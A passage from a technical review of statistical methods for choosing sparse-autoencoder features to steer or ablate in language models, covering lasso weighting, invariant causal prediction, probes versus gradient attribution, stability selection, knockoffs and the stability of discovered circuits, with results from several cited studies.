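The edit in the first row is the same as the L2 edit. In the second, the readout is more active in ordinary text, so changing it carries a larger penalty and most of the edit shifts to the mechanism. In the third, the two features usually rise and fall together. The penalty is then highest for an edit that moves both in the same direction, and the edit with the lowest penalty changes only the readout. Taking correlation into account can therefore shift an edit away from the mechanism, because the weighting penalises changes to what is common in the reference text, which may or may not include the mechanism.

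Because the penalty is quadratic, it does not usually set any feature's change to exactly zero. The zero in the third row is a coincidence of the numbers. A developer who wanted a short list of features would have to add an L1 penalty or a budget.

In practice, the weighting made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and compared COAST with Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the steering direction without any weighting. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate ranged from 0.7 points below Slerp's to 2.1 points above it. Accuracy on unrelated tasks differed by at most about 0.3 points. Both methods did much better than adding a steering vector in the usual way, so most of COAST's advantage over that approach probably comes from keeping the activation's length constant.

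They also report a correlation below −0.9 between their cost and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the data points came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so an unweighted cost might have correlated with accuracy almost as strongly.

Treating the edit as a lasso problem suggests weighting it by a different matrix, the average of g_i g_iᵀ over unrelated prompts, which is the second moment of the sensitivities. The edit changes the output score on an unrelated prompt by about g_i·δ, and this weighting penalises such changes. It is the same as adding those prompts to the lasso with a target of 0. The matrix measures the side effect on a particular output, whereas the second moment of activations measures only how much the edit disturbs directions that the model often uses. However, it requires gradients and a choice of outputs to protect,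 and it would miss side effects on any others.

### Choosing prompts from different settings

Unlike any change to the penalty, changing the prompts can remove the proxy's advantage altogether, as the tick-or-cross prompt did in the example. The statistical basis for changing the prompts is invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues that looks for variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

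*Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction* (2021) describes one way to test a set of variables, which is to regress the outcome on the set and check whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment. The procedure then returns only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

The three-variable regression example shows how cautious this procedure is. In that example, y = x₁ + x₂, and the proxy x₃ is correlated with both true variables in one setting and with neither in the other. A regression on x₃ alone fails because its coefficient is 1.2 in the first setting and 0 in the second. The pair x₁ and x₂ passes, but so does x₁ alone, because its coefficient is 1 in both settings and the leftover part, x₂, has the same distribution in both. x₂ alone passes for the same reason. The sets {x₁} and {x₂} have no variable in common, so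 the procedure returns nothing. The lasso, by contrast, finds the true pair if enough of the pooled data comes from the second setting.

If we add a third setting in which x₁ and x₂ both vary twice as much, x₁ alone fails because the leftover x₂ is larger there, and x₂ alone fails too. Every set that still passes contains both true variables, and the procedure returns exactly those two. Breaking the proxy's correlation was enough to stop the procedure from returning it, but identifying the true variables also required settings in which their own distributions differed.

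*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that causes imply invariance, but invariance does not generally identify the causes without very many environments or further assumptions. The procedure controls the risk of naming a false cause even when the environments hardly differ, but it will then usually return few causes or none.

With thousands of features, nobody can test every set. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* therefore recommends a first round of selection by regression on the pooled data. The lasso is a reasonable choice because the second round can remove the false variables it selects. But the second round cannot restore any part of the mechanism that the first round drops.

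The guarantee also assumes random errors that are independent of the true variables. A language model's activations are fully determined by the prompt, so the errors of a linear regression come mostly from missing variables and nonlinearity. Yin and colleagues point out for CircuitLasso that such errors need not be independent of the predictors. Even the true features could then fail the test because their effect is not linear.

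A developer can still apply the idea to edits, though without the formal guarantee, by grouping the prompts by setting and checking which sets of features have a single edit that hits the targets in every group. In the tick-or-cross example, the readout alone fails because changing it has no effect in the second group. The mechanism alone passes with a change of −2.5, and the pair passes with the same change to the mechanism and none to the readout. The mechanism is the only feature in every set that passes.

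*Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction* notes that one can form the groups by splitting existing data by any variable that the outcome does not influence. For refusal, this could be the prompt's language, format or topic. Splitting by whether the model refused would not be valid, because refusal is the outcome. If a developer knows of only one useful split, such as chat against code, the edit will at least have to work in both settings, but a proxy that has the same effects as the mechanism in both will still pass.

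## Features that predict a behaviour and features that change it

Researchers often rank features by how closely their values correlate with a behaviour and then edit the top ones, which is simpler than optimising an edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example where this goes wrong. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. They ranked the model's features with FDFI, which scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" only to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit changed the activations only a quarter as much.

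They picked this example after the fact as an illustration, but the problem behind it is general.

### Why prompts alone cannot settle an edit's effect

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have the same value on every prompt, and the model's output is

(1 − t)x₁ + t x₂

for some number t. On every prompt the output equals x₁, whatever t is, so the prompts carry no information about t. But if we add 1 to x₁ alone, the output changes by 1 − t. That is 1 if t = 0, nothing if t = 1 and −2 if t = 3. A correlation, a difference of means or a regression coefficient would be the same in all three cases, so none of them can reveal the size of the edit's effect or even its sign.

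Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the average edit is not a linear combination of the differences between activations on the prompts studied, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with any first-order effect of that edit, positive or negative. The proof adds to the model a function that is zero on all the prompts but slopes in the direction of the edit. More prompts help only if their activations vary along the part of the edit that the existing differences don't cover.

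In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the span of the observed differences. A figure this high is almost inevitable with so few prompts, because the differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands.

The proposition allows the model to be almost any smooth function, but trained networks may be more regular. Correlations could therefore still be a useful guide in practice, though they can't guarantee anything. But relying on them is usually unnecessary, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can also compute its gradients.

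### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

To compare the two approaches, Guo and colleagues turn a correlation into a prediction about an edit. They use a probe, which here is a linear regression of the output on the activation's component along a feature's direction. The predicted change in the output is the probe's slope times the average size of the edit. The attribution instead multiplies the edit on each prompt by the model's gradient on that prompt, then averages the products over prompts.

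They show that the gap between the two is always made up of three terms, and give a small example of each. The last column below adds the average change from making the whole edit.

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (Stein residual) | x is −1 or 1, the output is x³, the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other variables (omitted-variable term) | x₁ = x₂, the output is x₂, the edit adds 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
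| Edit size varies with sensitivity (edit-gradient covariance) | x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first example, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the second, the probe assigns the effect of x₂ to x₁, which is the proxy problem again. In the third, the edit is large where the output is most sensitive, and the probe misses this because it uses only the average edit. This term is zero for steering because steering makes the same change on every prompt.

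In the third example, the probe's prediction is still correct for the full ablation. The attribution is twice the actual effect because the curve flattens going from 2 to 0.

### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model, on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step on the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient attributions matched the actual effect almost exactly, which is expected because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step.

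Larger steps are a harder test for attribution. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation, attribution had the correct sign for 93–98% of features. When the step was five times that size, the error was more than half of the attribution value for 39–74% of features, depending on the model and the method of choosing features.

For ablations of single features, gradients predicted the sign of the actual effect in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. The probes used only the last token, where many features never fire, so they often predicted no change. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong, which pushed the probes' accuracy below 50%. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases. Probes therefore predict the direction of an ablation's effect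 poorly, though not as poorly as the 17–35% figures suggest.

They also used six methods to choose sets of up to ten features for each task, then ablated each set on new prompts. These are the average sizes of the effect, ignoring its sign, in standard deviations of the log-probability:

| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
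| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

Attribution beat correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients on every task in every model. It had an advantage because its feature sets had the largest predicted combined effect, which is close to what the test measured. Its lead over FDFI is uncertain, and FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. A larger effect does not necessarily mean a better edit, since these figures leave out side effects and whether the answer became more or less likely.

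Features chosen by their activity can still affect the model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features in Gemma-2-2B that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to certain words and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine of the selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating random sets of features that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 94% on average. Across three types of SAE and four tasks, ablating the selected features always did more damage than ablating the average random set.

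However, Hoang and colleagues also found that few features had a consistent effect on the output when ablated in different contexts. This makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy a word, because ablating it makes whichever word the model is copying less likely. Such a feature can be essential to a task but useless for steering towards any particular output. Its average attribution for one answer could be close to zero, so researchers who rely on that average might overlook it.

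### What gradients leave open

Guo and colleagues point out that attribution does not establish whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or whether it is the only mechanism behind it. In the earlier example of a flattering model, ranking features by sensitivity would place the readout above the mechanism. In the Turkish example, ablating the 23rd feature made the correct answer more likely. The feature therefore reduced the answer's probability on this prompt, so it can't be how Gemma recalls the language spoken in Turkey.

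Gradients can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both features equal 1. A small change to either feature has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either one alone has no effect either, but ablating both reduces the output from 1 to 0.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3-1.7B, using three features related to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three at the same strength produced text with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of the content in 7 of 72 completions. The same failure occurred in 6 of 2,400 completions with random directions that distorted the activations about as much, and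 in none of 360 with five other sets of three features.

They conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing grounded text. That seems too strong, because about nine in ten completions did not show the failure, at least by their strict test. The other sets also caused plenty of more ordinary damage, such as repetition. But the result is a good reason to test features together as well as one at a time.

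### Different directions with the same effect

Guo and colleagues' proposition shows that observing activations does not determine an edit's effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the effect does not determine the edit either. To first order, steering with v changes the outputs by αJv, where α is the strength and J is the matrix of sensitivities of every output to every entry of the activation. If some direction u satisfies Ju = 0, then

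J(v + u) = Jv

so v and v + u have the same effect, and there are infinitely many such vectors. If v makes a model more honest, we can't conclude that v is how the model represents honesty.

The algebra is simple, but it requires a direction u that has no effect on any output. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that such directions exist because language models have more parameters than they need. For two vectors to be interchangeable on all prompts, the same u must have no effect on any prompt's output, which is a stronger requirement. Directions with very little effect are probably common, though, and they would be enough to cause problems in practice.

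Their experiments are less convincing. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards traits such as formality and truthfulness, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector. The average difference in trait scores over ten random vectors was below 0.2 standard deviations for every trait, which they treat as negligible. But a vector of length 1 is small compared with the model's activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 35 in the same Llama model, three layers later. Most random vectors of length 1 would probably have made little difference, whether or not J has inert directions.

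Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two methods, one based on the difference between contrasting prompts and the other on the direction of greatest variance. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but their scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors even pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. Two vectors can give similar scores because they are equivalent or because neither does much, and comparing them only with each other can't show which is true.

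A preference for small edits would select one vector from a set of equivalent ones, usually by removing the part that doesn't affect the output. This avoids needless changes, but it doesn't help distinguish a readout from a mechanism when both affect the output.

### What a feature's label predicts

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength and found effects that the label did not predict. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fired on disclaimers such as "as an AI". Subtracting it at a moderate strength reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest, but also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was otherwise about as fluent and varied as usual.

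In Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening a disclaimer feature by a moderate amount reduced the rate of disclaimers from 88% to 34%, and the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. This case is less clear because only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. The standard checks for broken text flagged none of the answers because they detect very short outputs and repeated single words or characters, not repeated phrases. A developer who relies on these checks could mistake damaged text for a successful edit.

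Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with introspective answers and found no others that cleanly switched the model from one style to another. But edits strong enough to change the style usually also damaged the text, so the screen doesn't show how rare such features are.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied the relation between labels and steering on a larger scale. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had another model rate whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

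The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, which means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2. Some of the improvement may come from choosing the best-performing subset for each SAE. But selecting features by another measure of their effect on the output also helped in all three models, which supports testing what features do before steering with them.

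An SAE's interpretability was almost unrelated to its percentage gain in steering score from this selection (rank correlation −0.07). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. But SAEs that already steer well have less room to improve, so interpretability could still be positively related to the final steering score, even if it is almost unrelated to the gain.

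Mueller and colleagues found that clamping a feature can have wide side effects even when the feature closely tracks one concept. A good label is therefore a reason to try a feature, but the feature's effects need to be measured separately.

### Features of the data and features of the model

All of these tests start from features produced by an SAE. Some interpretability researchers object to this because they think analysing a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the data rather than features the model uses.

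Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers independently. The activations will still contain the curve, and an SAE may learn many features for different parts of it. These features would describe the activations accurately and might be easy to interpret, but no later step in the model would use the curve.

An SAE can also divide relevant information differently from how the model uses it. Suppose the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features can represent each input with one active feature, such as "red square". Separate features for colour and shape would need two active features per input, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. The activations could be identical if later layers used the combinations instead.

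Critics of this argument reply that the combinations are still useful. Someone who wants the effect of red can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and knowing which concepts a model represents is valuable even if the model groups them differently. But the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and are much harder to interpret. The defence therefore depends on SAE features being easier to understand, not on their matching the model's own variables. The grouping also affects how many features a sparse edit has to change, since removing red takes two features here when the model may use only one variable.

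SAEs can find separate features as well as combinations. If three colours and three shapes were all present at once, and every pairing counted as a combination, an SAE would need six active units for separate features and nine for combinations. The sparsity penalty would then favour separate features. But the choice still depends on which description is sparser, and the model may use the other one.

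Another reply is that researchers can edit each feature and discard those with no effect. This can remove features that represent structure the model doesn't use, such as the curve. It is less useful for finding the right division, because editing a direction that only overlaps with the model's own variable will also have an effect.

It may therefore be better to use information about later computations while learning the features. Researchers can train an SAE to preserve the model's final output, include gradients in the training, or use a transcoder, a network that predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse features. None of these fully solves the problem. For example, if a layer only rotates its input, the unused curve will still be in its output, and a transcoder could learn features for it just as an SAE would. Decomposing the model's weights would depend less on the data,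 but researchers would still need inputs to work out what the parts mean.

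## Checking whether the selection is stable and how many choices are false

A selection can be wrong because some features happened to fit the sampled prompts, or because of a correlation that any similar sample would contain. Before editing anything, a developer can look for features selected by chance by repeating the selection with different prompts, different settings and a retrained autoencoder. These checks are much less useful for finding errors that recur every time.

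### Two features that are nearly the same

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the outcome are 0.80 and 0.78 in one sample of prompts. At λ = 0.2, the lasso gives them coefficients of 0.60 and 0. It leaves out the second feature at every λ down to about 0.01. In another sample, the covariances could easily be reversed, and the lasso would then keep only the second feature.

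The elastic net adds a squared term to the lasso's penalty. Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, write the penalty as

λ[α(|b₁| + … + |b_p|) + ½(1 − α)(b₁² + … + b_p²)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two terms. Splitting a coefficient equally between two identical features leaves the L1 term unchanged but halves the squared term, so the elastic net prefers to share. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the coefficients in the example are 0.42 and 0.24. In a sample where the covariances were reversed, the coefficients would swap but both features would stay in.

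Running both the lasso and the elastic net is therefore a quick way to find substitutes that the lasso has left out. In a steering edit, two features are substitutes when they have similar sensitivities. Running both methods does not show which of these features belongs to the mechanism. The elastic net is as likely to keep irrelevant near-copies as useful ones, which is consistent with its many false discoveries in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues.

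### Counting how often a feature returns

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turn this kind of comparison into a general procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and record the share of runs in which each variable appears.
4. Keep the variables whose share reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

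One test used 115 measurements of vitamin production in a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as candidate variables. Shuffling the values of all but six genes across the samples created variables that were certainly irrelevant. A lasso tuned for prediction selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When genes were ranked by how often the lasso selected them, the top four were all unshuffled.

The procedure also comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections, V:

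E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Let p be the number of candidates, q the average number selected per run, and π the threshold, which must be above one half. The argument assumes that an irrelevant variable is selected in a given run with probability at most q/p. It is then selected on both of two separate halves of the data with probability at most (q/p)². To reach the threshold π, a variable must be selected on both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the possible splits. An irrelevant variable does so with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

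For example, suppose a developer has 16,384 features, selects 50 on average per run and uses a threshold of 0.9. The bound is 0.19 false features per study, or about one in every five studies.

The q/p step needs two assumptions. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant variables must be statistically interchangeable, so that all are equally likely to be selected. Features in a language model are unlikely to meet the second assumption, because some fire far more often than others and some correlate with the mechanism. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well on two real sets of variables with simulated outcomes, but it does not cover proxies.

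### How near-copies split the count

Stability selection can also discard important features. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) covers an outcome that depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on a visible one. The analyst sees the visible variable and two noisy copies of the hidden one. Faletto and Bien prove that, for a suitable range of effect sizes, the lasso tends to select one of the copies first and the visible variable second. As the sample grows and the copies become more accurate, the proportion of subsamples in which each copy is selected tends to one half, while the visible variable's proportion tends to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, stability selection would keep only the visible variable, although either copy predicts the outcome better.

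More copies make this worse. In a simulation with 200 observations, Faletto and Bien used ten copies, each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable. Any of the ten would have been the best single predictor, but the lasso selected them less often than many weaker variables.

Their remedy is to group the variables and count the runs in which the lasso selects at least one member of a group. In the case with two copies, nearly every run then counts as selecting the pair. Similar error bounds hold for groups. The members of a group can also be averaged into one variable, with more weight on those selected more often. For an edit, this averaging would mean building one steering direction from several near-identical features.

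The developer has to supply the groups or estimate them, usually by clustering. Clustering by correlation would find near-duplicates but would probably miss a concept the SAE has split into features that rarely fire together. Grouping doesn't necessarily remove false selections either. Hussami and Tibshirani propose running the lasso separately within each cluster and then reweighting the clusters. In a simulation with two uncorrelated blocks of variables, this lowered the median prediction error from 7.16 to 4.76, but the median false positive rate was 43%, against 40% for the ordinary lasso.

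### A proxy that the lasso selects every time

In the three-variable example, the lasso selects the proxy in every large enough sample. Random halves of the data contain different prompts but have about the same correlations between features, so the share of halves in which the lasso selects the proxy is close to 1. Stability selection therefore can't expose a proxy that the selection method consistently prefers, although it can show when features are interchangeable.

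Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated almost the same case, with 200 observations of 200 variables and a correlation of ρ between the proxy and each true variable. When ρ is above 0.5, the lasso always includes the proxy. If it selected exactly the proxy and the two true variables on every run, the bound on the number of false selections would be 0.056 at a threshold of 0.9, but the true number would be 1. The bound fails because the proxy is not interchangeable with the other irrelevant variables.

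A later version of the theory, *Variable selection with error control* (2011), avoids this assumption by changing what counts as an error. It bounds the number of selected variables that the underlying method, such as the lasso, would rarely select, instead of the number that are irrelevant. So a proxy that the lasso nearly always selects doesn't count as an error.

Varying the penalty is more helpful here than varying the data. In the randomised lasso, also from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, some features get a higher penalty on each run, chosen at random. Suppose each feature's penalty in the three-variable example doubles with probability one half. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be 1 for an ordinary penalty and 2 for a doubled one. When λ is small, the lasso leaves out the proxy x₃ if

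0.6(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₃

This is true for three of the eight equally likely combinations, so the proxy's share falls to 62.5%. The true variables stay at 100%, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them from the proxy. If the proxy's correlations were 0.7 instead of 0.6, its share would be 87.5%, only just below the threshold. A larger penalty increase would bring the share back to 62.5%.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can select the right variables in much larger problems where the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof assumes that no small set of variables is close to redundant, so it does not cover near-duplicate features.

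### Artificial copies as a control group

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the real ones but have no connection of their own to the outcome. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false variables among those selected. At a rate of 10%, about ten of 100 selected variables will be false on average, though any particular study may have more.

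The original knockoff method applies to linear regression with at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced a more general version, called model-X, which allows the outcome to depend on the variables in any way but requires the analyst to know how the variables are distributed.

The analyst creates a copy of each variable from the variables alone, without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of originals with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. A copy of the chemistry feature, for example, must have the same correlations with the other features as the original does. The procedure is then as follows:

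1. Fit a lasso to the originals and the copies together.
2. For each feature, compute W_j, the absolute value of the original's coefficient minus that of its copy's coefficient.
3. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W_j ≤ −t), divided by the number with W_j ≥ t, is at most q, the chosen false discovery rate.
4. Keep every feature with W_j ≥ t.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, the lasso is as likely to favor its copy as the feature itself, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false.

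This handles the proxy in the three-variable example better than plain stability selection does. Given x₁ and x₂, the proxy x₃ adds no information about the outcome. The lasso still tends to use it, but the copy of x₃ has the same correlations with x₁ and x₂ and works just as well. The proxy might still be selected in a particular run, but it has no systematic advantage over its copy. If x₁ is missing from the candidates, however, x₃ does add information, and selecting it counts as a correct discovery.

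Knockoffs also detect less when features are strongly correlated. In a common construction, where every variable has variance 1, each copy has a correlation of 1 − s with its original, and s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. A single pair of features with a correlation of 0.99 therefore limits s to 0.02 for every feature. Each copy then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, so W_j will be close to zero for most features. Constructions that allow a different s for each feature can limit the problem to the near-duplicates.

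### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to select features that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. The 32,768 candidate features came from an SAE trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, and the data were 4,096 labelled sentences. Estimating the correlations among all the features from so few sentences was impractical, so Enkhbayar first kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 of them.

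With 129 selections, the rule allows at most 11 features with equally large negative scores. Chance alone clearly doesn't explain that many selections, but the guarantee behind the 10% figure is doubtful. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features were normally distributed. Unlike real SAE features, the copies would have negative values and almost no exact zeros, so swapping them with the originals would change the joint distribution. The preliminary simulations with the wrong distribution in *Panning for Gold* do not establish that the guarantee holds for data like these.

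The first filter did not use the sentiment labels, so it did not favour features for matching them. But it discarded 98% of the features, including any that fire rarely but predict sentiment well. The third-highest score belonged to a feature active on only 5% of inputs, so the filter may well have discarded others like it. The filter also changes what a discovery means, because if it removes the feature that best represents sentiment, a correlated feature among the remaining 512 can take its place and pass the test.

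Knockoffs limit false selections but not missed ones, so they don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. Some of the rejected features may carry a signal too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar also interprets large negative scores as signs of misleading features, but irrelevant features produce negative scores by chance, and the method depends on this.

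Even with perfect copies, knockoffs test conditional association, not causation. A feature passes if it helps predict the outcome once the other candidates are known. In Enkhbayar's study the outcome was a human label, so the selected features may help predict a review's sentiment without affecting what the model writes. Enkhbayar recommends combining knockoffs with interventions for this reason.

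### How stable are discovered circuits?

Circuit searches usually score each connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections above a cut-off. Choosing a sparse edit by attribution involves similar steps, so evidence about the stability of circuits is also relevant to these edits.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple language tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. Bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, gave a mean index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The mean was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799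 with paraphrased prompts, though they did not paraphrase the prompts for one task.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, by changing the connection and rerunning the model. The effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, and with a faster gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. A modest change in the sample of prompts can therefore move many connections across the cut-off.

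The choice of settings sometimes mattered even more. When Llama had to complete a date range with a later year, two configurations produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections, with only about three in common. But the circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 0.19 and 0.20. An accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that another analyst would find the same one.

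Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also point out that when stability is low, more prompts or better estimates might produce a consistent answer, or several circuits may fit equally well even with unlimited data.

### Varying the analyst's choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how far two competent analysts could disagree about the same model. The study varied seven choices, such as how to score connections, how to ablate them and how to decide when a circuit is good enough, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations for one task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used.

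Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next, from 28.5%, described a small one mainly in the late layers. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 0.04, partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. For example, a circuit of 10 connections and one of 200 cannot have an index above 0.05.

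The fairest comparison is between circuits of the same size, looking only at whether they are mainly in the early, middle or late layers. On this measure, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the searches found something about the model, but a single circuit is not enough to show even roughly where the mechanism is.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) borrows the idea of counting how often something is selected from stability selection, but varies the pruning settings instead of the data. The method computes one graph of a model's features and their effects on each other for a given prompt, then prunes it with several combinations of thresholds. Connections that survive every combination form the core. Others that survive at least half are possible alternatives, and the rest are treated as noise. The combinations must not be nested. If each one kept everything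 that a stricter one keeps, the core would just be the circuit from the strictest combination.

On 50 factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the core kept about 81% of the total strength of the connections. On 47 of them, it kept more than an equally large set chosen by ranking connections by influence. Parekh also copied the activations of the core's features from one prompt into another with a different answer. Over 20 prompts, this shifted the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random features and 1.6 for features of similar influence. The core therefore contains features that affect the output, but selecting features that survive every threshold does not formally bound false discoveries. All the pruned circuits also come from the same graph, so they share any errors in it.

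### A guarantee against small changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Circuits* that parts of a circuit would survive certain changes to the dataset. Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability p_del, runs the circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if the estimated probability of selection is reliably above a threshold τ and excludes it if that probability is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise it makes no decision and leaves the component out of the circuit.

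With 99.9% confidence, each decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is the whole-number part of

log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del

For images, the standard settings were τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, which give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. With the same τ, covering 59 changes would require deleting about 99% of the examples on each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

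The certified circuits were also smaller. On a task where GPT-2 small had to identify who received something, the ordinary circuit needed 30% of the connections to answer every question correctly, while the certified one needed 13%. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, the best accuracy was 85% with ordinary circuits and 91% with certified ones.

The differences look larger for images. On one set of unusual photographs, the full model classified 7% correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%, so these results do not show that the circuits recognise crocodiles better than the full model does.

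The method removed some plausible proxies. For digital watches, it kept neurons that responded to watch faces and left out many that responded to hands and wrists. This probably worked because hands appear in some photographs of watches but not others. If every photograph had included a wrist, the method could have kept the wrist neurons too. Similarly, it could include a chemistry feature in a refusal circuit if every harmful prompt were about chemistry.

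### Retraining the autoencoder

All these checks can use the same SAE, but retraining the SAE may produce different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting values. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature in another SAE.

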